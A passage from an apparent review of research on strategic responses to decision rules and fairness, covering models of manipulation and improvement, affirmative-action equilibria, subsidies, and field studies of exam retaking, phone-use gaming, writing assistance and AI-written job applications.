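The researchers used data on credit card defaults, incomes, diabetes and simulated mobile payments. They used the same linear classifier and cost function whether the constraint was public, private or partly known. The equalised odds gap adds the difference in acceptance rates between groups among the qualified to the difference among the unqualified. Like the gap in overall acceptance rates, it widened as people learned, from 0.170 after five rounds of slow learning to 0.217 after 40 rounds of fast learning.

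We would expect this if publishing only the list narrows the gaps by confusing people. People who have worked out the constraint respond just as they would if the decision maker had announced it. Lv and colleagues report that beliefs quickly settle on the right constraint, even when people start with a 51% belief in a wrong one. That is hard to reconcile with the learning rate of 0.002 in their main experiments. Under their formula, 40 rejections like the one above would raise a person's belief only from 50% to 53%. The smaller gaps may therefore reflect the behavior of people who had learned almost nothing about the constraint.

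### Copying people who resemble you

Individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly, encourages people to copy accepted peers. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* models this in three steps:

1. Each person sees some of the accepted people who resemble them. In different versions, these are everyone within a certain distance, the closest few on the most visible features, or a random selection in which closer people are more likely to appear.
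2. They choose one of these people and move close enough to count as similar, if acceptance is worth the cost.
3. If they see nobody to copy, they stay where they are.

The researchers compared two linear classifiers with the same penalty for treating similar people differently. They designed one for people who respond independently, as in the standard model, and trained the other on simulations of people copying their peers. In those simulations, they swapped a fifth of the visible peers at random so that the classifier wouldn't rely on exactly who could see whom. They repeated each test ten times, using six real datasets and one artificial one.

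When people copied their peers, the standard classifier typically lost 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. On the artificial data, it was 75.9% accurate, compared with 86.1% for the classifier that accounted for copying. It also gave different decisions within 10.2% of similar pairs, compared with 5.1% for the other classifier. When half of the people copied and half responded independently, the standard classifier lost only 1 to 2 points of accuracy.

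These results show that a decision maker does worse if it trains for the wrong kind of response, but they don't show that people respond by copying. In the simulations, copying also got more rejected people accepted than responding independently did. This difference must come from how the simulations handled costs or searched for the best response, because someone who knows the rule could make any move that a copier makes and so should do at least as well.

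The study doesn't compare social groups, but the running example suggests that copying could change who benefits from a shared threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and people respond only if they can see an accepted person within 0.1 of their own score. Nobody who starts below 0.65 then has anyone to copy, so the lowest starting score that gets in is 0.65 for both groups, instead of 0.5 for A and 0.625 for B. The acceptance rates are equal, but the rule rejects qualified people who make up 15% of each group, and accepted people in B still face twice the cost of those in A with the same starting score.

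## Does the answer change when effort makes people better qualified?

Most of the models so far treat effort as manipulation, so each group's share of qualified people is fixed and the rule affects only who is accepted. If effort makes people better qualified, the rule also affects how many people are qualified. Groups with the same abilities and costs can then end up with different shares of qualified people, and a remedy can strengthen or weaken the incentive to become qualified.

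### How equal groups become unequal

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, explain how this can happen when employers promote workers to a better job:

1. Workers learn what it would cost them to become qualified, and decide whether to invest.
2. Employers see each worker's group and a noisy score, such as a test result. They can't see who invested.
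3. Employers set a threshold for each group. The fewer qualified people they expect in a group, the higher its threshold, because a good score is then more likely to be luck.
4. Workers expect these thresholds when they make the decision in step 1.

If promotion is worth 1, investing pays when its cost is no higher than

gain(σ) = TPR(σ) − FPR(σ),

where TPR(σ) and FPR(σ) are the chances that a qualified and an unqualified worker reach the threshold σ. Like the benefit of imitation in Zhang and colleagues' model, the gain is small when the threshold is very high or very low.

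For example, suppose that a share 1 − σ² of qualified workers and (1 − σ)² of unqualified workers score σ or higher. The gain from becoming qualified is then 2σ(1 − σ). If employers weigh both kinds of error equally and expect a share π of a group to be qualified, their best threshold is 1 − π. In each of two groups, 10% of workers can become qualified for free, 15% at a cost of 0.35 and 45% at a cost of 0.4. The other 30% face costs too high to be worthwhile at any threshold.

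If employers expect 70% of a group to be qualified, they set the threshold at 0.3. The gain from investing is then 0.42, so everyone with a cost of 0.4 or less invests, and 70% are qualified. If employers expect only 25% to be qualified, they set the threshold at 0.75. The gain falls to 0.375, so the workers with a cost of 0.4 don't invest, and 25% are qualified. Employers' expectations are correct in both cases, even though the two groups started out identical.

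### What a quota does

Suppose employers hold the first belief about a group that makes up 90% of workers and the second about a small group. They promote 78% of the large group and 16% of the small one. The government then requires equal promotion rates. Coate and Loury show that this quota can correct employers' belief about the small group or make it worse.

| Small group | No quota | Quota, belief corrected | Quota, belief persists |
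|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Gain from investing | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qualified | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| Promoted | 16% | 78% | 74% |

In the last column, employers still expect few qualified people in the small group, so they can meet the quota only by lowering its threshold a long way. Unqualified workers then have a good chance of promotion, so workers in the group have less reason to invest. Those with a cost of 0.35 stop investing, and the qualified share falls from 25% to 10%. Coate and Loury say that employers who respond this way patronise the group.

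The small group's gains then depend on the quota staying in place. If the government withdrew it, employers would set a threshold of 0.9 and promote 3% of the group, far fewer than before the quota. But in the second column, the government could withdraw the quota without changing anything.

Group welfare is a poor guide here because it doesn't count being qualified as a benefit. The small group's welfare is 0.74 when the belief persists and only 0.55 when the quota corrects it, because in the first case most members get promoted without making any effort.

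Coate and Loury think rewarding workers directly for advancement is more reliable than forcing employers to promote them. In the example, a 10% bonus for promoted members of the small group would raise what members gain by investing from 0.375 to 0.41. Workers with a cost of 0.4 would invest, employers would lower the threshold to 0.3, and the government could then stop paying the bonus.

### When separate rules help

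In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, Liu, Wilson and colleagues extend this model to groups whose qualified members differ in the features the decision maker sees. For example, recommendation letters often describe competent men and women differently. The decision maker fits its rule to the current population, people decide whether to invest, and the decision maker refits the rule. These steps repeat until neither side changes, though that may never happen.

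In one of their models, the decision maker weighs several features. Each group has a set of weights that classifies its members perfectly, but those weights differ between groups. Suppose the rule that is perfect for one group misclassifies a quarter of the qualified people and a quarter of the unqualified people in the other. The gain from investing is then 1 in the first group and 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in the second. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.25 in both groups, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second invest.

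If the decision maker gains more from a correct acceptance than it loses from a wrong one, it prefers the rule that suits the group with more qualified people, so that group continues to have more of them. A compromise rule would lead 60% of each group to invest, but any small difference between the groups would make the decision maker favour one of them again. If wrong acceptances matter more, the decision maker prefers the rule that suits the group with fewer qualified people, and it keeps switching between the two groups' rules.

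Unequal costs make this worse. Suppose group B's costs are spread between 0 and 3, while group A's stay between 0 and 1.25. Even under the rule that is perfect for B, only 33% of B would invest, compared with 40% of A. The decision maker would therefore return to A's rule. The table shows where the groups end up from there, with and without a subsidy covering a third of B's costs.

| Rule | A qualified | B qualified, no subsidy | B qualified, with subsidy |
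|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 80% | 17% | 25% |
| Separate | 80% | 33% | 50% |

Separate rules and subsidies both help B, and they work best together. But under a shared rule, the subsidy can be a risk for A, because reducing B's costs makes the rule that suits B a second stable outcome, in which 50% of B but only 40% of A are qualified.

Liu and colleagues prove that separate rules never lower any group's final share of qualified people if a perfect rule exists for each group. Without perfect rules, separate ones can lower that share. In the promotion example, separate thresholds keep the small group's qualified share at 25%. If employers had to use one threshold for everyone, they would set it at 0.345, because 65.5% of all workers are qualified. The small group's gain from investing would rise to 0.45, and its qualified share to 70%.

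The researchers also ran simulations on the Federal Reserve's credit-score data, with assumed investment costs. When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the final share of qualified people among white and Asian borrowers and lowered it among Black and Hispanic borrowers, by less than 3 percentage points in each case. When costs clustered around two values, the effects could be much larger and depended on how many people were qualified at the start.

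Subsidies are safer but can still fail. Liu and colleagues prove that lowering a group's costs creates an equilibrium with more qualified people, even without a perfect rule, but the group may never reach it. In the simulations, lowering the average cost for Black borrowers from 0.6 raised their qualified share at first, but the share fell again once the average dropped below 0.35. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.3, the share cycled instead of settling. This can happen because a lender that expects nearly everyone to be qualified accepts nearly everyone, which removes the reason to invest.

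### When people can manipulate or improve

People can often choose between improving and manipulating. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that improvement costs more than manipulation but usually raises a score further. Both have uncertain results. When improvement is not too costly, people just below the threshold manipulate, because they need only a small increase, and people further below it improve.

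A decision maker can use this to steer people. Suppose manipulation costs 0.2 and adds 0.1 to a score, while improvement costs 0.3, adds 0.3 and makes the person qualified. A group's scores are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, and people who start at 0.5 or above are already qualified. If the threshold is 0.5, those who start between 0.3 and 0.4 improve, while those who start between 0.4 and 0.5, a fifth of the group, manipulate and are accepted without being qualified.

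At a threshold of 0.6, everyone who starts between 0.3 and 0.5 has to improve, because manipulation would no longer get them accepted. The share who improve rises from 20% to 40%, and everyone the rule accepts is qualified. People who start between 0.5 and 0.6 are worse off, because they now have to manipulate to be accepted even though they were already qualified.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under certain conditions, a firm that anticipates people's responses sets a higher threshold than one that doesn't, and that this leads more people to improve, even though the firm is only trying to avoid errors. But if most of a group is unqualified and some of the proof's conditions fail, the higher threshold can be too high for people to reach, so fewer improve.

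A fairness constraint can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve because it usually lowers that group's threshold. If it lowered the threshold in the example from 0.6 to 0.5, half of those who would have improved would manipulate instead. The advantaged group's threshold usually rises, which encourages its members to improve. These effects can occur even if both groups have the same costs.

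The researchers simulated these effects with credit-score data on the same four groups of borrowers. Everyone faced a cost of 0.2 for manipulation and 0.3 for improvement.

- **If the firm anticipated responses,** nearly everyone in all four groups became qualified. It could satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity with only small changes to its thresholds.
- **If the firm ignored responses,** either constraint reduced the share of Black borrowers who ended up qualified. Under demographic parity, it accepted about 60% of qualified Black borrowers and 30% of unqualified ones after people had responded.

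The first result depends on improvement raising scores by an implausibly large amount. The researchers cite evidence that improvement raises credit scores by 45 to 85 points, or about 8% to 15% of the range from 300 to 850. In the simulation, however, it raises unqualified people's scores by 45% to 85% of the range. With realistic figures, many people would be too far from the threshold for improvement to help.

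The cost of improvement also matters. When the researchers set it at 0.9 and the cost of manipulation at 0.1, nobody improved, and even a firm that anticipated people's responses had to change its thresholds substantially to satisfy the constraints.

### Can conflicting fairness criteria become compatible?

Some fairness criteria conflict when groups have different shares of qualified people. Suppose a rule accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both group A and group B. If 60% of A and 20% of B are qualified, 86% of the people accepted from A are qualified, but only 50% of those from B. The rule has equal error rates but lacks predictive parity, which requires the same share of accepted people to be qualified in each group. Theorems from 2016 and 2017 show that no rule can satisfy both criteria unless it makes no errors or the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

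If people can become better qualified, a decision maker may be able to make those shares equal. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, ask when a single policy can do this and also satisfy demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity. They measure all of these after people respond to the policy, which avoids the reversals that occur when a constraint applies only to the original data.

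With one score and unequal costs, equal error rates give both groups the same gain from investing in Coate and Loury's model. Group B's costs are higher, so fewer of its members invest whenever the gain is positive. Somerstep and colleagues prove that in this setting the criteria can all hold only if nobody in either group is qualified.

With several features, the decision maker can use those that people can change to influence how much they improve, and those that people can't change to adjust the error rates. The next table gives an example in which changing features costs group B twice as much as group A.

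| Feature | Weight in A's rule | Weight in B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changeable, affects qualification | 0.5 | 1 |
| Changeable, irrelevant | 0.87 | 1 |
| Fixed, affects qualification | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fixed, irrelevant | 1 | 0.87 |

The cost of changing features is c/2 times the sum of the squared changes, where c is 1 for A and 2 for B. People raise each changeable feature by its weight divided by c. Both groups therefore raise the relevant feature by 0.5, and their shares of qualified people stay equal if they start out the same. Effort is also 0.5 per person in both groups, so in this model, meeting the criteria also equalizes effort.

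But the rules reward irrelevant features, and members of A spend three quarters of their effort on one of them. This is hard to avoid because, under the conditions Somerstep and colleagues use, the weights on changeable features can't match their true importance in both groups if the groups' costs differ.

Their proof also assumes features with bell-shaped distributions, quadratic costs, and groups that differ in either costs or starting skills but not both. In a simulation with both differences, their training method nearly satisfied the criteria on the training data but fell further short on new data. The decision maker has to know how people will respond and has to use a different rule for each group, which the law may forbid.

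Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, change the stakes instead. The stakes are how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than with an unfavourable one, for example because of a larger benefit or a smaller fine. The decision maker first randomises some decisions to give the groups equal error rates. It then sets each group's stakes so that the same share of each group chooses to comply, that is, to do what the rule rewards. Penn and Patty prove that this can always satisfy equal error rates and predictive parity together, without discouraging compliance in either group.

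If one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, as this literature usually assumes group B's are, the stakes have to differ between groups. If the two groups' cost distributions cross, equal stakes can work, but this may require rewarding people for not complying. Penn and Patty give an example of each case.

| Costs in each group (mean, standard deviation) | Stakes | First group complying | Second group complying |
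|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 1, 1 | Zero for the first, positive for the second | 50% → 50% | 16% → 50% |
| 0, 2 and 1, 1 | Equal and positive | 50% → 84% | 16% → 84% |
| 0, 2 and −1, 1 | Equal and negative | 50% → 16% | 84% → 16% |

People with negative costs would comply even without a reward. The first group in the top row gains nothing from a favourable decision. Positive stakes for both groups would also work. For example, both could reach 84% if the second group's stakes were twice the first's.

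Doubling the value of acceptance for B has the same effect on its members' incentives as halving their costs. Unequal stakes therefore work much like a subsidy, but the money goes to everyone who is accepted, including those who made no effort. In their proof, Penn and Patty use a rule that accepts half of the people who don't comply. They chose it to keep the mathematics simple and don't recommend it for practical use.

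### What a subsidy is worth when it pays for real improvement

In the running example, a half subsidy at a fixed threshold of 0.625 costs the decision maker twice what group B gains and lets in another 12.5% of the group. If those people have only manipulated their scores, the subsidy is a loss overall.

If the same effort makes them qualified, the subsidy is worthwhile overall as long as each additional qualified person is worth more than 0.5 to the decision maker or others, beyond what acceptance is worth to that person.

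The decision maker also no longer needs a high threshold to guard against manipulation. It could lower the threshold to 0.5, because everyone who reached it would be qualified. This removes the main danger of subsidising manipulation, which is that the decision maker raises the threshold in response. With the subsidy, B's welfare would rise from 0.5 to 0.625.

When people can choose between manipulation and improvement, a subsidy for improvement alone can replace a higher threshold. The table uses the earlier group whose scores are spread between 0.3 and 0.8, with manipulation at a cost of 0.2 and improvement at 0.3.

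| Threshold | Subsidy for improvement | Qualified in the end | Wrongly accepted | Group welfare | Subsidy per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.6 | None | 100% | None | 0.84 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 100% | None | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Without a subsidy, the group has higher welfare at the lower threshold, although fewer of its members end up qualified. The higher threshold is better for the group only if being qualified is worth more than 0.3 to a person aside from the benefit of being accepted, for instance because the skills are useful elsewhere.

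The subsidy removes this trade-off by making improvement cheaper than manipulation. It raises the group's welfare by 0.10 compared with the higher threshold, at a cost of 0.06, because qualified people no longer have to manipulate their scores. A decision maker that pays for the subsidy has no reason to raise the threshold, since that would only increase the cost of the subsidy.

But the subsidy must apply only to improvement. If it also lowered the cost of manipulation by 0.15, people who start between 0.4 and 0.5 would keep manipulating, and a threshold of 0.5 would still admit them unqualified. A funder would therefore need to pay for courses that teach the subject, not coaching that only raises the test score, though many courses do some of both.

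## What does evidence from real applicants show?

Field studies support the assumption that changing one's data costs some people more than others. They give much less support to the assumption that people respond in the best possible way, and none measured the welfare of a high-cost group. Most results so far, including the simulations on credit-score data, use costs that researchers chose. The studies below observed how people behaved when costs differed or changed, or tested tools that change those costs.

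### Who retakes an entrance exam?

One of the simplest ways to raise an exam score is to retake the exam, but only about half of the students who take the SAT do so. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020) found this in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, using records of nearly 14 million Americans from the high-school classes of 2006 to 2014. Low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely to retake the exam than high-income students. Black, Hispanic and Native American students were 9 points less likely than white students, and income explained only part of that difference.

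This is what we would expect if retaking costs group B more, but the researchers observed who retook the exam, not the cost of retaking it. The fee can't be the whole explanation. It was about $40 to $60, and low-income students could get a waiver covering their first two attempts, yet 53% of students who used a waiver for their first attempt never made a second. Timing also matters. Over 40% of minority students first took the SAT in their final year of school, compared with just over 20% of white and Asian students. Starting that late left them few chances to retake it before college deadlines, which a subsidy covering only the fee would not change.

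To estimate what retaking achieves, Goodman and colleagues needed students who retook the exam for reasons unrelated to their ability. They found them around round numbers. A student who scores 1490 is slightly more likely to try again than one who scores 1500, although the two are almost equally able. For students whom the round number sways,

effect of retaking = (difference in outcome at the round number) / (difference in retaking at the round number).

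Retake rates differed by only 0.9 percentage points between students on either side of a round-number score. The estimated effect of retaking on enrolment at four-year colleges was 13 points, so the difference in enrolment between the two groups was about 0.12 points. Detecting such a small difference takes a sample of this size (12 million students who had time to retake the exam).

Retaking raised four-year enrolment by 30 percentage points among low-income students and had little effect among high-income students. The effect was 20 percentage points for minority students and 8 for others. These figures may be too high for the average student, because people who chase a target score could be unusually keen to go to college. But even a much smaller effect would be hard to reconcile with the assumption that people act whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Goodman and colleagues suggest that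 students underestimate or undervalue what they would gain.

The results also show how hard it is to classify a change as manipulation or improvement. On average, the second total score was 46 points higher than the first, on a scale that went up to 2400. This could reflect learning or just familiarity with the test. But most colleges combine a student's best result in each section, and on that measure scores rose by 88 points. Nearly half of that 88-point gain came from the way colleges combine scores, which lets luck in one section raise a student's score even if the student has learned nothing.

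Nearly three quarters of the four-year colleges that used SAT scores said they considered only a student's highest scores. This is a problem for the proposal to discourage manipulation by adding noise to scores, because the proposal works only if each applicant gets a single noisy score.

Goodman and colleagues observed where students enrolled, but not admissions decisions or students' effort or welfare. They calculate that equal retake rates could close up to 10% of the income gap in four-year enrolment among all high-school graduates. This assumes that colleges wouldn't raise their standards and would have room for the additional students. If places are fixed, some of the students who gain places would displace other applicants. If colleges raise their standards, students could end up worse off, as in the subsidy theorem of Hu and colleagues.

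### Putting a price on manipulation

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) estimated manipulation costs directly. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that many Kenyan lenders use to calculate credit scores, but the researchers paid cash instead of making loans.

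The experiment had three stages:

1. In weeks without incentives, the app recorded each person's usual behaviour.
2. In other weeks, it offered a randomly chosen payment for changing one behaviour, such as a small sum for each text sent. The size of the response revealed the cost of the change.
3. Finally, it offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if an algorithm classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some people could see the algorithm's formula and others couldn't.

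The researchers assumed that the cost of a change rises with its square, so that

change in behaviour = payment per action / cost parameter.

The cost parameter was 0.591 for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts. A payment of one cent per action would therefore lead a typical person to make about 1.7 more calls a week, or send about 29 more texts.

Costs also varied between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than someone at the 10th. This is a little more than the two-to-one ratio in the running example, but that ratio is between social groups rather than individuals. The only personal characteristic the researchers linked to cost was self-reported skill with technology, and people who reported high skills found manipulation 10% easier. If groups differ this little, most of the unfairness from unequal costs would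 be between members of the same group.

The figure of 2.5 is rough. The raw estimates for individuals were so noisy that the researchers shrank each person's unexplained deviation to 0.5% of its original size. They also assumed that if one person finds a behaviour twice as costly to change as someone else does, that person finds every behaviour twice as costly to change. Because the experiment assumes proportional costs, it can't test that assumption, which many of the theorems about groups also rely on.

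Knowing the costs helped the decision maker. The standard algorithm for identifying high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. An algorithm adjusted for manipulation deducted 0.107 cents, because people can easily change how many texts they send. Across three classification tasks in which people could see the formula, the typical error in payments was $4.31 with the adjusted algorithm and $4.93 with the standard one. Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy and the average payment, but not how the adjustment affected the welfare of richer and poorer participants.

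Few lenders could run an experiment like this, but they may be able to use forecasts instead. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The forecasters underestimated the costs of manipulation, but the correlation between their implied costs and the measured ones was 0.75. Such forecasts may be enough to show which features are easiest to manipulate, though the researchers didn't ask the forecasters how costs differ between groups.

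### Do people find the best response?

In the Kenyan experiment, people who were paid to look like high earners had trouble doing so. The algorithm rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who couldn't see the formula made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts a week, the opposite of what would have helped them. Those who could see it made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the experiment is only weak evidence that publishing a rule leads people to respond correctly.

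Laboratory evidence suggests that complexity is part of the problem. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' college-application task, fewer people found the best way to divide their time when there were more parts or when the parts counted unequally.

| Parts of the application | Participants who found the best division |
|---|---|
| Two, equally important | 21 of 27 |
| Four, equally important | 14 of 25 |
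| Two, unequally important | 5 of 24 |
| Four, unequally important | 1 of 24 |

In the last condition, 18 people spent time on the least important part, although any time spent there was wasted. When the parts counted equally, those who made mistakes put too much time into the part with the lowest starting score. The standard model doesn't predict this, but it may be how people naturally approach a weakness.

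Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that the decision maker can do worse when people misjudge its rule, because qualified people may fall short while unqualified people overshoot and get in. They give a simulated example in which qualified people are better off on average when everyone misjudges the rule, because the decision maker adjusts the rule to the mistakes. The user study didn't measure acceptance or welfare.

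These results favour measures such as the social burden, which don't depend on how people respond. They also suggest that a simple rule might help people who can't afford advice, although none of these studies tested that.

### What happens when good writing becomes cheap?

If good writing in a job application is only a form of manipulation, software that makes it easier to write well should lead employers to hire worse workers. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) tested this in a randomised trial on a large online labour market, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*.

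The trial included 480,948 people who joined the platform in June and July 2021. Half of them received automatic suggestions about spelling, grammar and style as they wrote their profiles, which serve as their résumés. Among people whose profiles the platform approved, about 3% of those without the tool found work in their first month. The tool raised that figure by 8%, or about a quarter of a percentage point. People with the tool didn't send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the difference probably came from how employers read their profiles.

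Employers gave the two groups almost identical private ratings, 8.84 out of 10 for workers with the tool and 8.835 for those without it. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that better writing helps employers see what a worker can do. This supports Keswani and Celis's argument that changing how a person looks to a decision maker can correct a mistake.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, though. If the tool increased hires by 8%, only about 7% of the hires in the group that had it were extra. Even if employers had rated those workers a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, which is within the 0.1 margin of error. The researchers calculate that they could have detected a much smaller drop in the quality of the extra hires, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic.

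The trial also shows that a tool can help a disadvantaged group without closing the gap. People from countries where English isn't the main language made more spelling mistakes, and the tool improved their spelling more than it did other people's. But it didn't raise their chance of being hired any more than it raised other people's.

| Hired in the first month | Without the tool | With the tool |
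|---|---|---|
| From the US, UK, Canada or Australia | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| From other countries | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The gap between the groups was about 2.5 points without the tool and 2.7 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers observed hiring, pay and ratings, but not how much time or effort the tool saved. They also couldn't tell whether the extra hires displaced other workers. If so, the benefit to jobseekers as a whole would be smaller than 8%.

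Besides correcting mistakes, language models can write the whole application. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal with their price. The researchers used a language model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailored proposals took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. Once the models were common, employers placed much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better tailored ones had taken less effort.

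Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written proposals revealed nothing about ability.

| Outcome | Change when proposals reveal nothing |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Workers' total surplus | −4% |
| Employers' total surplus | up by less than 1% |

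Workers' surplus here means what workers gain from being hired minus their costs, including the cost of writing. This makes it the closest measure to group welfare in any of these studies, but it comes from a simulation, and the researchers broke down hiring by ability, not by social group.

The study is evidence against the assumption that costs are unrelated to qualification within a group. On Freelancer.com, able workers found it easier to write a good proposal, so good proposals helped employers identify them. Making writing effortless removes the disadvantage of people who find it hard for other reasons, such as a lack of time or fluent English, but the able members of that group then find it harder to stand out.

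The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. The 2021 tool corrected errors in a general profile, which can make existing information easier to read. A language model can produce a tailored proposal for someone who has barely read the job description, which removes the information that the applicant's effort used to provide. The earlier trial also gave the tool to only half of the new arrivals, who were competing with established workers, so it couldn't show what happens when everyone has one.

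### How much does it matter which model an applicant uses?

If everyone has access to a language model, groups that face different costs may instead differ in the quality of the model they can afford. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, measured how much this could matter. They had 11 models write cover letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The other two, small free models that run on a laptop, represented applicants without a paid subscription.

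The two free models ranked last. When the evaluators saw only the cover letter, letters by the worst model scored 0.53 points below average and letters by the best scored 0.45 above. Most of this difference disappeared when the evaluators also saw the CV, and the best model was then only 0.12 points above average. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates were 2.25 points apart on their CVs alone. In the worst combination of writing models, about 2 of 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate because of the model they used.

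Pagan and colleagues also found that some models favoured their own writing. The strongest preference was 0.22 points when the CV was included, and one model showed almost none. In earlier research that the paper cites, models preferred their own résumés to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time.

The best tool depends on who is reading. With only the cover letter, GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, beat the newer GPT-5-mini, but the order reversed when the CV was added. An applicant who pays more therefore won't always get a better result, which complicates the assumption that group A can change every feature at least as easily as group B, whatever the rule.

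The study measured scores and rankings, not hiring or welfare, and the researchers assigned the models instead of observing who uses which model. The comparison with models that run on a laptop may also exaggerate the disadvantage of people who don't pay, since many of them can use a free online chatbot.

### Giving every résumé the same edit

An employer can't see which model an applicant used, so it can't give a lower threshold to people with worse tools. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, suggest editing everyone's résumé again. Their scheme works as follows:

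1. The employer chooses a scoring system and a threshold, and keeps both secret.
2. Each applicant submits either their original résumé or a version edited by their own language model, whichever would score higher.
3. The employer runs the submitted résumé through its own model.
4. It accepts the applicant if either the submitted version or its own version reaches the threshold.

Editing is free in this setup and changes only the style of a résumé, not facts such as the applicant's experience. Groups A and B start with equally good résumés, but A has a better model for editing them. The result of each edit is partly random.

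Take a résumé that would fail without editing. Let q_g be the chance that it still fails after an edit by group g's model, and q_E the chance that it fails after an edit by the employer's. Under the usual rule, the applicant gets in with probability 1 − q_g. Under the two-ticket scheme, the probability is

1 − q_g · q_E,

so the gap between the groups shrinks from q_B − q_A to q_E(q_B − q_A).

Suppose the chance of failure is 0.4 with A's model, 0.8 with B's and 0.5 with the employer's. The table also shows what happens if the employer edits the résumé several times and keeps the best version.

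| Edits by the employer | A accepted | B accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 5 | 98.8% | 97.5% | 1.3 |

The scheme equalises costs because everyone gets the employer's edit for free, and it most helps applicants whose own edits were likely to fail. Unlike a subsidy for group B, it doesn't require the employer to know each applicant's group.

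The guarantee depends on the threshold staying the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that the threshold stays the same if the employer wants no false positives and its model is no better than A's. The threshold must then already be too high for an unqualified person with A's model, so the employer's edit can't help such a person reach it. With a stronger model, the employer might have to raise the threshold, which could hurt qualified people. However, the proof that the gap disappears after many edits requires a model at least as good as A's. The employer's safest choice is therefore the model A uses, if it can find out which one that is.

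Extra edits may also achieve less than the table suggests. The calculation treats each edit as an independent draw, but when the researchers edited real résumés twice, the second edit changed little.

The researchers tested the scheme on 520 résumés from the technology sector, half from designers and half from project managers. Applicants counted as qualified if their occupation matched the job. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to both group A and the employer.

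| Model available to group B | Job | Qualified people accepted, usual rule → two tickets | Gap between groups, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11% → 14% | 10 → 5 |
| None | Designer | 22% → 38% | 27 → 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9% → 11% | 9 → 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26% → 30% | 15 → 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Project manager | 12% → 13% | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Designer | 33% → 36% | 0 → 1 |

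The two-ticket scheme helped most when group B had no language model. It made little difference when B had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, so its benefit depends on how far free tools lag behind paid ones. Even with the scheme, the employer rejected most qualified applicants because it set a very high threshold to avoid false positives.

The résumés were real, but the applicants' responses and the hiring decisions were simulated. The scoring software mainly compared the words in a résumé with those in the job description. An employer that uses a language model to score applications would face the self-preference that Pagan and colleagues measured. Editing every résumé with the same model might let all applicants benefit from this preference, but nobody has tested this. It also would not restore the information that employers lose when everyone's application is equally polished.
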